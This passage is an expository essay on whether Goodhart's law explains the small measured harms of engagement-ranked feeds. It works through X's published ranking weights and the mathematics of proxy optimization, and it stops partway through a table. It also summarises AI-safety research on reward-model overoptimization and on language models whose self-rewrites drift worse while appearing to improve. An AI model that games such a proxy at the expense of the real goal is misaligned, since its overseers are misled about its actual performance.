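# Whether small measured harms from recommender systems count against Goodhart's law

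## Recommenders, proxies and Goodhart's law

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or articles each person sees on a service such as X, YouTube or Facebook. Most recommenders rank items by estimated engagement, meaning how likely the person is to click, reply or keep watching. Engagement is easy to record, so it serves as a proxy for what the person gets out of an item, which is much harder to record. Goodhart's law is the observation that such proxies tend to fail once somebody optimizes them, and recommenders have become a standard example.

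Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, makes the usual case. Google used hours of YouTube viewing as a proxy for viewers' happiness. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, this favoured conspiracy videos, because viewers who came to distrust other media kept watching YouTube. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported much the same complaint about X, whose algorithm was said to favour posts that draw engagement by making people angry.

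Field experiments suggest that Goodhart's law may be weaker than its reputation. Researchers who changed people's feeds and then measured political polarization have mostly found small effects, or none they could detect. A defender of the law can answer that a feed is a weak optimizer, so its effects should be small. That answer may be right, but it may also be a way of shielding the law from any evidence. To tell which, we need to be clear about what quantity the law concerns and whether the experiments measured it.

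### How a feed ranks posts

X is a well-documented case, because the company publishes its ranking code. X (2026) describes the order of operations in the notes to that code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others come from a search across the whole of X: one model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers match best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts the person has blocked. Next a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability that this person will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

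score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Then it sorts the posts by score and keeps the top of the list.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August 2026 code, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case later checks remove something. A few of the predictions are quantities rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the person will spend looking at the post. Each predicted second earns the post 0.004 points.

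Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights from the same release: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the chance that one particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. X's developers added a note to the code to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any noticeable effect.

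The example below shows how the formula ranks a pleasant post against a quarrelsome one competing for the same viewer. The weights are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Pleasant post | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% → 0.020 | 2% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% → 0.020 | 0.1% → 0.020 |
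| Report | −234 | 0.002% → −0.005 | 0.008% → −0.019 |
| Score | | 0.060 | 0.111 |

The quarrelsome post scores much higher because people are likely to reply to it, even though it is half as likely to be liked and four times as likely to be reported. No term in the sum measures whether the viewer will be glad to have had the argument.

X adjusts posts' scores before settling their final order. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%, and a final step spreads out similar posts. X also keeps changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the December 2026 release, Mick puts the weight for a like at 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" at −55.72, the fourth change to that weight since August.

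The basic design is older than this code. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published a formula that also summed weighted probabilities. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reproduces Jeff Allen's reading of it, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. Allen thought the formula was very similar to one at Facebook.

### Why engagement is only a proxy

People engage with things they do not value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives three examples: a user replies to a post out of anger, clicks on an item just to find out what it is about, or watches addictive videos out of temptation. Each raises the engagement count, but none is good evidence that the user was better off.

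Engagement still carries some information about what users value, and some actions carry more than others. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to estimate how much each action carries, using data from millions of Twitter users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and started from one action whose meaning seemed clear, assuming that a user who pressed "See less often" on a tweet did not value it. They then used a statistical model to infer what the other actions implied. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. In August 2026, X gave a reply a much higher weight than a repost. The two orderings are not strictly comparable, since X's weights also compensate for how rare an action is, but they suggest that a platform can weight an action heavily for reasons other than what it reveals about value. The researchers'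 estimate depends on their assumption about "See less often", and they could check the estimate only by qualitative argument, because nobody has a direct record of value to compare it with.

Let V be the goal, what the user (or the designer on the user's behalf) actually wants from the feed, and let U be the proxy, the engagement score. The error X is the difference between them, so that U = V + X. This error has at least two sources. The model may be wrong about whether the person will reply, and the person may reply to something worthless. The negative weights on reports and "not interested" are meant to reduce the error, so the platform X's score is presumably a better proxy than a raw count of clicks.

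### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version, which Thomas quotes, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens or how bad the outcome is. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as a point where more optimization is "ineffective or harmful". The difference matters for recommenders, because a feed that is getting worse for its users is a more serious problem than one that has stopped getting better.

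Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split the law into at least four mechanisms, and the later paper with Manheim tightened the definitions.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four mechanisms. If the proxy U equals the goal V plus noise X, then an option with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X. Garrabrant illustrates this with basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is well short of seven feet. In a feed, the top post ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model overrated it. Garrabrant considers this mechanism by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. It is benign because, if no other mechanism is operating, the post with the highest score is still the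 best bet, even though it will usually turn out less good than its score suggests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at very high proxy values. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two causes: the proxy may come from a model that fits ordinary cases well enough but is too simple for extreme ones, or the world itself may work differently at the extremes. On a feed, an extra ten minutes of viewing may well indicate a good video, but a session that runs until four in the morning more likely indicates compulsion.

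Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy in a way that does not improve the goal. For example, viewing time and enjoyment are correlated, but turning on autoplay lengthens viewing without making any video better. Garrabrant notes that this does not happen when the optimizer only chooses among existing options and does not cause anything. A feed that only sorts existing posts is therefore fairly safe from causal Goodhart, and the risk comes from the design of the app around the feed.

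In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. Once creators learn what a ranking formula favours, they produce it, for example by writing posts only to collect replies. X appears to have this problem. Mick found labels in its code for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a rule that the ranking should ignore predicted replies to such posts, though the public code does not show whether the rule is switched on. Thomas offers an older example, also from Chaslot. Among 84,695 YouTube videos, one from the Russian state outlet RT was an extreme outlier in the number of channels whose videos led to a recommendation for it. Thomas takes this as a strong sign of gaming, and it is consistent with gaming, but an outlier alone does not show how it came about. Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original law, and suggests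 keeping the proxy secret as a partial defence against ordinary human adversaries, whereas X has published its weights.

The mechanisms often occur together. All of them depend on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects or alters options to raise the proxy. Garrabrant describes it as sampling more and more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant use a cutoff that options must clear, and raising the cutoff raises the pressure. Another common measure is KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the optimized choices have moved from what the process would have produced without optimization. A feed that picks 35 posts from a few thousand exerts more pressure than one that picks 35 from a hundred.

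### Shortfall, forgone value, loss and side effect

"The proxy failed" can mean several things, which a small example helps separate. Suppose a news site has a thousand articles and shows a reader ten. Suppose also that it could measure each article's worth to that reader in points, and that it expresses its click predictions in the same points, so that the average article scores 5 on both. Ten articles picked at random would also average about 5 on both. Now suppose the site instead shows the ten articles with the highest predicted clicks, and that these average 9 for predicted clicks and 7 for worth to the reader.

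The shortfall is the gain in the proxy minus the gain in the goal. The proxy rose by 4 points and the goal by 2, so the shortfall is 2 points.

The forgone value is what the reader missed because the proxy was imperfect. If the site could have sorted articles by their actual worth to the reader, its top ten would have averaged about 7.8, so the forgone value is 0.8. This is less than the shortfall because part of the predicted gain was never available, since no ten articles on the site were worth 9 points each to this reader. The forgone value is the loss that matters to the reader, whereas the shortfall mostly matters to someone who believed the predictions.

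Optimization causes a loss when the goal ends up lower than it would have been without the optimization. There is no loss here, because the ten articles at the top of the click ranking average 7, while a random choice averages 5. If the ten had averaged 4, say because the top of the ranking was full of misleading headlines, the reader would have lost 1 point. Whether there is a loss depends on what the ranking is compared with. If a site's editor used to pick articles averaging 7.5, switching to the click ranking would make the reader worse off, even though the ranking beats a random choice.

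Suppose the site searches a hundred thousand similar articles instead of a thousand. If worth and error both follow bell curves of equal width, which fits the figures above, the gain in the proxy rises from 4 points to about 6 and the gain in the goal from 2 to about 3. The shortfall grows by half, but the reader still gets a better list than before. Evidence that the gap widens with optimization pressure is therefore not evidence that more pressure eventually makes things worse. Overoptimization is the range in which raising the proxy further lowers the goal, and this example does not reach it.

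A side effect is a change in something the proxy was never meant to track. For example, reading the ten articles might make the reader a little more hostile to the other political party. This would be a side effect because predicted clicks were meant to track the articles' value to the reader, not hostility between parties.

Political polarization is a side effect in this sense, and either it or the shortfall can occur without the other. If a person loses an evening to celebrity gossip and regrets it, the feed had a large error but no effect on polarization. Someone who reads fierce partisan columns, and on reflection is glad to have read them, may become more polarized by a feed that served exactly what they valued. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Ranking tweets by what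 users said they wanted, which is arguably closer to V than engagement is, reduced angry and partisan content but also risked reinforcing echo chambers.

So a study of polarization does not measure the shortfall directly. It could do so indirectly if the error in engagement consists largely of divisive material, but that would need its own evidence. If V is defined more broadly, to include the health of a country's politics as well as what the user gets from the feed, then polarization is one component of V. A null result would show that this component had not moved much, but the rest of V would still be unmeasured.

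## Calculating the shortfall that noise alone predicts

If a feed optimizes too weakly to do much harm, we should be able to calculate how much harm to expect from it. Regressional Goodhart is the natural place to start because its size follows from a short calculation. The calculation assumes that noise is the engagement score's only flaw. Some posts score too high and others too low, but the errors are unrelated to how good the posts are.

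As before, a post's score is U = V + X, where V is its worth to the reader and X is an error. Both V and X follow bell curves (normal distributions). They are independent, so knowing how good a post is gives no clue to the error in its score. For convenience, we set both averages to zero, so a post with V = 0 is average and a post with V = −1 is worse than average.

### What a high score implies about a post

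Suppose that V and X have the same variance, so that worth and error follow the same bell curve. A post that scores 4 is then as likely to be worth 3 with an error of 1 as it is to be worth 1 with an error of 3. The same is true of any other two numbers that add up to 4, so the post's expected worth is 2, half its score.

When the error varies less than the worth, more of a high score is likely to be real. A post of worth v reaches the score u only if its error is u − v, and the chance of that combination is proportional to

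exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X))

As a function of v, this product is another bell curve, with its centre at u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Putting the averages of V and U back in gives the general formula for the expected worth of a post that scores u:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

This is the first equation in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), although they write X for the goal and Z for the noise. They also prove that, if the goal is normally distributed, the formula holds approximately for noise with other distributions, provided the noise stays within a narrow range.

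The fraction at the end is the slope, which is the average increase in worth for each extra point of score. It is 0.8 if the error has a quarter of the variance of the worth, 0.5 if the variances are equal and 0.2 if the error has four times the variance. The slope also equals the square of the correlation between score and worth, so a slope of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71.

### Picking the best of n posts

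A feed searches for posts with high scores. The simplest model of this search is best-of-n, which takes n candidate posts at random and shows the one with the highest score. The pressure in this model is n, and the only other quantity the calculation needs is the typical highest value among n draws from a bell curve.

The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1) is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. It has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ as a good approximation for n between 2 and 100 million. This formula comes within 0.01 of all three values.

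Let V and X each have variance 1. Their sum U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning post's expected score is 1.41 times the expected maximum. For ten posts this is 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.18. The slope is 0.5, so on average the winner is worth 1.09 and the other 1.09 is error. With a perfect proxy, the winner would be the best of the ten posts, worth 1.54 on average, so the forgone value is 1.54 − 1.09 = 0.45.

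The same steps give the figures for larger searches. Gains are measured relative to a random post, in standard deviations of worth among the candidates.

| Options searched | Proxy gain | Goal gain | Shortfall | Goal gain with a perfect proxy | Forgone value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

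A real feed shows many posts rather than one, which lowers the figures somewhat. For the news site that showed ten articles out of a thousand, the multiplier is about 2.7 instead of 3.24, but the rest of the calculation is the same.

The shortfall is small when optimization pressure is low enough, as a defender of Goodhart's law would expect. It is zero with one candidate, because there is nothing to choose, and 0.40 with two. But it grows fastest over the first few candidates, and ten already produce nearly a third of the shortfall that a million produce. A feed would therefore have to optimize very weakly for that alone to make the shortfall negligible.

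After that the growth is slow. Going from ten options to a million, a 100,000-fold increase, only about triples the shortfall. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a comparison of ways to compute these numbers, illustrates the diminishing returns with a simple upper bound, √(2 ln n). It also gives the expected maximum of ten billion draws as about 6.45, only twice the figure for a thousand.

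The shortfall is a constant share of the proxy gain, because the slope does not depend on n. That share is Var(X) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is half in every row of the table. Someone who could measure both gains on one scale should therefore find the same share missing from a weak optimizer as from a strong one. Weak pressure is a reason to expect a small shortfall in points, but not to expect the goal to rise as much as the proxy.

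The quality of the proxy can matter more than the size of the search. With 1,000 options, raising the error variance from 1 to 4 increases the shortfall from 2.29 to 5.80 and the forgone value from 0.95 to 1.79. Searching a million options with the error variance still at 1 increases both by less. Cutting the error variance to 0.25 with 1,000 options reduces the shortfall to 0.72 and the forgone value to 0.34. So a small shortfall could mean that the feed barely optimizes, or that engagement is a better proxy than its critics think.

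### Checking the formula against data

An item's worth to the reader is hard to observe, so this check is hard to run on a feed. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the same arithmetic where the goal can be measured. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, to improve at tasks such as school mathematics. The proxy was the model's accuracy with a given rewrite on a small set of questions, and the goal was its accuracy in general, which they estimated from separate questions.

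For each batch, Hu and Tang picked the rewrite with the best score on the small set and compared its measured advantage over the batch average with its advantage on the other questions. The slope is the ratio of the two. Across nine settings and question sets of 8 to 256 items, the bell-curve formula's predictions differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. The rewrites' effects did not quite follow a bell curve, and using their actual distribution reduced the average error to 0.034. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage was real.

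This is good evidence for the formula when the error is due to luck, in this case which questions were in the set. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because part of the error in an engagement score comes from people replying to things they do not value, and that part may well depend on the kind of post.

The experiment also shows that the shortfall, unlike forgone value, can be corrected by rescaling the scores. Hu and Tang estimated the slope and multiplied each winner's measured advantage by it. In a test with 16 questions, this brought the average to within 0.6 percentage points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points before the correction. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggests the same remedy for anyone who knows how proxy and goal are related, which is to calculate the goal value to expect from a given proxy value. If the platform in the example above halved all its predictions,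 it would no longer expect too much from its top post. But the ranking would not change, so readers would see the same posts and forgo the same 0.45, 0.95 or 1.42.

The shortfall is hard to measure in a field experiment because it depends on the scale of the proxy. X's proxy is a weighted sum of likes, replies and reports, and there is no natural way to convert that sum into worth to the reader. Forgone value and loss do not have this problem, because both compare one level of the goal with another.

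### Why noise alone does not cause a loss

The slope is positive whenever V varies, however large the variance of the noise. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected worth, and a bigger search finds a better post on average. The dispute over recommenders depends on this result, that noise alone can produce a shortfall but not a loss.

A harder search selects for more and more error, but the error never catches up because large errors become rare so quickly. For example, if the error has variance 1, a post worth 1 is about 1.6 times as likely to score 1 as a post worth 0, because the better post needs no error and the worse one needs an error of 1. The better post is about 12 times as likely to score 3, which requires an error of 2 for the better post and 3 for the worse one. A higher score is therefore stronger evidence that a post is the better one, even though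 a post that scores 3 probably has a large error too.

The result holds even if V is not normally distributed. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that with independent normal error, the expected value of a bounded goal never declines as best-of-n searches more options, whatever the goal's distribution. This guarantee holds for every distribution of the goal if and only if the error is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its probability density never bends upward. Roughly, each further unit of error has to be at least as hard to get as the last. The normal distribution and the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution are both log-concave. For any error that is not, Gui and colleagues show that some goal with just two possible values has an expected value that falls as the score rises over some range.

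Heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does, fail the test. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the difference between useless and harmful over-optimization to the tail of the error distribution. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that depend on the goal.

Noise alone predicts a small gain in the goal at low pressure and a larger one at high pressure. So if a study finds that ranking by engagement leaves people worse off than a random selection of the same posts would, even a small loss needs another explanation, unless it is a fluke of the sample. Gao and colleagues reasoned this way when the goal fell in their experiments, and concluded that either the noise did not meet their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

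The guarantee holds only on average, so a single pick can still go wrong. With equal variances and n options, the chance that the winning post is worse than an average one is exactly 1/(n + 1), which is one in eleven for ten options and about one in a thousand for a thousand. A reader can therefore find bad posts at the top of a feed that helps overall.

A weak correlation between score and goal among the top posts is not a sign of loss either. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items falls to zero as the cutoff rises, while the expected value of the goal can keep rising without limit. They call this case benign. In the equal-variance example, the correlation is 0.71 across all posts but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth by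 score. An analyst who looked only at those top posts might conclude that the score no longer works, although choosing from them is still far better than choosing at random from all posts.

The guarantee covers only the comparison with a random choice from the same candidates. Whatever was there before may have been better, as with the news site's editor. Hu and Tang consider a case in which every proposed change would make a system slightly worse, by the same amount, but noise makes some of the changes look like improvements. If the system adopts the best-looking change whenever it seems to beat the current version, its true performance drifts downward while every adopted change appears to be a gain. Proposing more changes at a time speeds up the decline, because at least one is then more likely to look like an improvement by chance. The adopted change is no worse than a random proposal,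 but it is worse than leaving the system alone. Hu and Tang class this as regressional Goodhart. The premise is plausible, since after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in their experiments improved on the instructions they were meant to replace.

Something similar could happen when a platform changes the pool of posts it draws on. Suppose posts from accounts a reader follows are worth 1.5 on average, on a scale where the platform-wide average is 0. A feed that shows the highest-scoring of ten posts from the whole platform gives the reader 1.09 on average, which is 0.41 worse than a random post from a followed account. Picking from a thousand posts raises the average to 2.29, which is better than the followed accounts' 1.5. Noise is the score's only flaw here, but the change still leaves the reader worse off unless the platform optimizes strongly enough.

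This matters for feed experiments because they rarely compare a ranked feed with a random draw from the same pool. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the long-running "chronological" feeds that platforms keep for comparison typically include some quality filters and diversity rules. The ranked feed uses many terms besides predicted engagement. If readers are slightly worse off with the ranked feed, part of the difference could arise because the "chronological" feed started with better posts. If the two feeds draw on similar posts, noise cannot explain the difference.

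### From the proxy to a side effect

Political polarization is not part of the sum U = V + X, but the same method gives a prediction for it. The model needs one more property of each post, say its hostility towards the other political party, and the correlation r between that property and the engagement score. If the two jointly follow a bell curve, then

average shift in hostility = r × expected maximum

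in standard deviations of hostility among the candidate posts. Statisticians call the property that comes along with the selected one a concomitant. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the general version of the formula and credits it to David and Galambos. If r is zero, no amount of optimization moves the side effect. If r is 1, hostility rises as fast as the score itself.

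Some evidence suggests that r is positive. Cunningham and colleagues brought together people from seven platforms, many of whom had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. They also cite an analysis of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political group roughly twice as often as posts about their own. But two studies they cite found less low-quality content in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. The rankings in both studies also included quality terms, and r has to describe the whole score, not just engagement.

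In a hypothetical feed, r is 0.1 and each post shown is the best of 1,000 candidates. The average post shown would be 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.32 standard deviations more hostile than a random candidate.

Researchers often measure feelings about a party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Suppose that seeing posts that were one standard deviation more hostile for several months would make a person feel 2 degrees colder towards the other party, and that the response is proportional. The feed then makes people feel 0.32 × 2 = 0.65 degrees colder towards that party than a random selection of posts would. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the effect is about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment that compared two groups once, at the end, would need about 15,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level.

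A tiny effect on attitudes is thus compatible with quite a thorough search. In the example, the engagement score rises by more than three standard deviations, while attitudes move by a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction comes from the weak correlation and the weak response rather than from weak optimization. With ten candidates instead of a thousand, the predicted effect is 0.31 degrees, and with a million it is 0.97. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 with only ten candidates gives 0.92 degrees, nearly as much as a million candidates give at r = 0.1. Inferring how hard the feed optimizes from a small change in polarization therefore requires separate estimates of r and of the response.

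The same r can come from the error or, as with the reader who was glad of the partisan columns, from what readers value. Suppose hostility has a correlation of 0.14 with the error and none with worth. In the equal-variance model, r is then 0.1, and a perfect proxy would remove the side effect. If hostility instead has a correlation of 0.14 with worth and none with the error, r is still 0.1 and the feed has the same effect on attitudes. But a perfect proxy would then make the side effect about 40% larger, because it would select more strongly for what readers value.

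Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely shift attitudes such as satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. This finding is consistent with either an effect of 0.65 degrees or no effect.

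## Checking which mechanisms turn a shortfall into a loss

A feed that serves people worse on average than a random selection of the same posts must violate at least one assumption of the noise model. The model assumes that errors are unrelated to worth, that very large errors are very rare, that nothing limits which combinations of worth and score exist, and that the reader stays the same. Some violations make optimization harmful from the first step, while others let it help for a long time and make it harmful only under heavy pressure. A small harm from a weak optimizer therefore fits the first kind much better.

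### Errors that favour bad posts

An engagement score may overrate bad posts more than good ones. Ragebait is an obvious candidate, since people reply to it and then wish they had not. The covariance of V and X, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, is then negative. If V and X jointly follow a bell curve, the average change in worth per extra point of score is

slope = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X))

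Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same ratio for very high cutoffs. The denominator is the variance of the score, which is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. If the covariance is below −Var(V), a higher score means lower expected worth, and the goal falls from the first step.

Suppose worth has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5. The variance of the score is then 2, so the proxy gains are the same as in the earlier equal-variance example. But the slope is −0.25 instead of 0.5. The reader loses 0.20 on average from choosing the higher-scoring of two posts, 0.54 from choosing the highest-scoring of ten, 1.15 of a thousand and 1.72 of a million.

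The covariance can be this negative only if the error varies more than the worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the worth varies more, Var(V) > Var(X), and prove that the goal then rises with the cutoff whatever the covariance. Their reassuring result therefore applies only to proxies that were already fairly good.

Under weak optimization, the sign rule holds even when the distributions aren't normal. Suppose a post's chance of appearing in a feed rises linearly with its score. The average worth of the posts shown then changes in proportion to Cov(V, U), which equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X). Weak optimization therefore causes a loss only if score and worth are negatively correlated across the candidates. So a small loss in a weakly optimized feed would suggest a bad proxy rather than a decent but noisy one, and the platform could expect more harm from optimizing it harder.

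### Rare, enormous errors

Heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefits of a search even when they are independent of worth. Suppose one post in a thousand gets a freak score, perhaps because a bot network clicks on posts at random, and every other post gets an accurate score. The freak errors vary so widely in size that the post with the largest one always wins, whatever its worth. If none of the candidates has a freak score, the best one wins, but otherwise the winner is an average post.

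| Posts searched | Chance of no freak score | Average worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

Searching a hundred posts is better than searching ten, but searching ten thousand is no better than picking at random, even though the winning score rises with the number of posts searched.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They keep every option whose score clears a cutoff and raise the cutoff without limit. If worth and error are independent and the error has a heavy enough tail, the average worth of the remaining options approaches the average of all options. The error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Its tail must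 also be heavier than the worth's by a factor that grows faster than the cutoff. They also prove that if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and worth has no upper bound, the average worth of the remaining options rises without limit.

How much a post's worth helps it reach a high score depends on the noise. With normal noise, a better post's advantage grows as the score rises. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls as 1/x³, the advantage shrinks. A post worth 1 is then about 3.4 times as likely as a post worth 0 to score at least 3, but only 1.4 times as likely to score at least 10 and 1.03 times as likely to score at least 100.

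Light selection still helps in this setting. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same result, describes how expected worth first rises and then falls as harder selection favours error over worth. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up, gives a short proof that it does not fall below its starting level. A post with an error of −2, for example, clears a cutoff of 3 only if it is worth at least 5, and posts worth at least 5 are better on average than posts in general. The same reasoning applies to every other error, and therefore to the mixture. Independent error of any shape can remove the whole benefit of optimization, but it cannot make expected worth lower than a random choice would.

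Kwa and colleagues also show that KL divergence can be a misleading measure of optimization pressure when errors are heavy-tailed. A system can raise its average proxy score without limit by very rarely producing an output that scores extremely high. Because these outputs are so rare, the system behaves much like the unoptimized one, so the KL divergence can be almost zero and performance on the goal hardly changes.

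To see whether real proxies have such tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to score a chatbot's answers roughly as human raters would. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one result for random strings was ambiguous. They then searched directly for text with extreme scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and require 13 nats of KL divergence, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. This is decent evidence of light tails, but it concerns the scores rather than the errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

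Feeds may be different, because X's formula mostly adds up weighted probabilities. None of these can exceed 1, so that part of the score has a ceiling and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the ceiling is high. If the model were certain that a viewer would copy a post's link, the post would get 20 points for that alone, whereas the posts in the earlier worked example scored about 0.1. So the errors could still behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that matters.

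### Freak errors on bad posts

A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a proxy's error is unlikely to be independent of the goal, because a proxy usually fails in particular kinds of situation. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that this would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall under heavy optimization even though open reward models seem to have light tails. Text that exploits a reward model's errors may also have features people dislike.

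If error and worth are not independent, the goal is no longer guaranteed to stay above its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case in which worth follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The errors are heavy-tailed, and the least worthwhile options tend to have the largest ones. Engagement farms that buy clicks for worthless posts would produce a similar pattern. As the cutoff m rises, the expected worth of the selected options falls to 0, the lowest possible value, in proportion to (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

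Light selection can still help in this model. With b = 4, the covariance of worth and error is −0.3η, and the variance of worth is 1. By the covariance rule, the goal rises at first if η is below about 3.3. A platform that tested its ranking only under light selection could therefore see an improvement and no warning of the collapse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case that would be even harder to notice. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of worth, but their tails are thicker for worse options. An analyst who checked the score's bias and variance separately for good and bad posts would find nothing wrong. Because the errors don't covary with worth, gentle selection improves the goal, but under extreme selection the goal's expected value falls without limit.

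### Limits and trade-offs

A feed may lack items with some combinations of worth and score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates extremal Goodhart with a proxy and a goal that follow correlated bell curves but are limited to points within a certain distance of the average.

Suppose a post's score and its value, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.71 and must fall within a circle of radius 5. Without the limit, a post that scores 4 would be worth 2.8 on average. The limit caps its value at 3, which matters only a little. But a post that scores 4.9 cannot be worth more than 1, and a post that scores 5 must be exactly average. It takes some tens of thousands of posts to find a score of 4 and many billions to find a score of 4.9, so searching a few thousand posts would be almost entirely beneficial.

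Extreme pressure returns the goal to its average here because the circle is centred on the average. With a boundary of another shape, the highest-scoring options could be actively bad. Garrabrant's example is sugar, which people evolved to like when it was scarce and came with nutritious food. Now that sugar is plentiful, many people eat enough to damage their health.

A limit on resources can cause a loss by forcing trade-offs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimizer whose proxy leaves out some of the things people care about. One of its examples is a recommender whose overall utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The paper represents limits on attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100. The designers'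 proxy counts only revenue and quality, because diversity takes a lot of effort to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

The example starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. The table below uses invented starting values and assumes the optimizer raises revenue and quality together, without wasting resources.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
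|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

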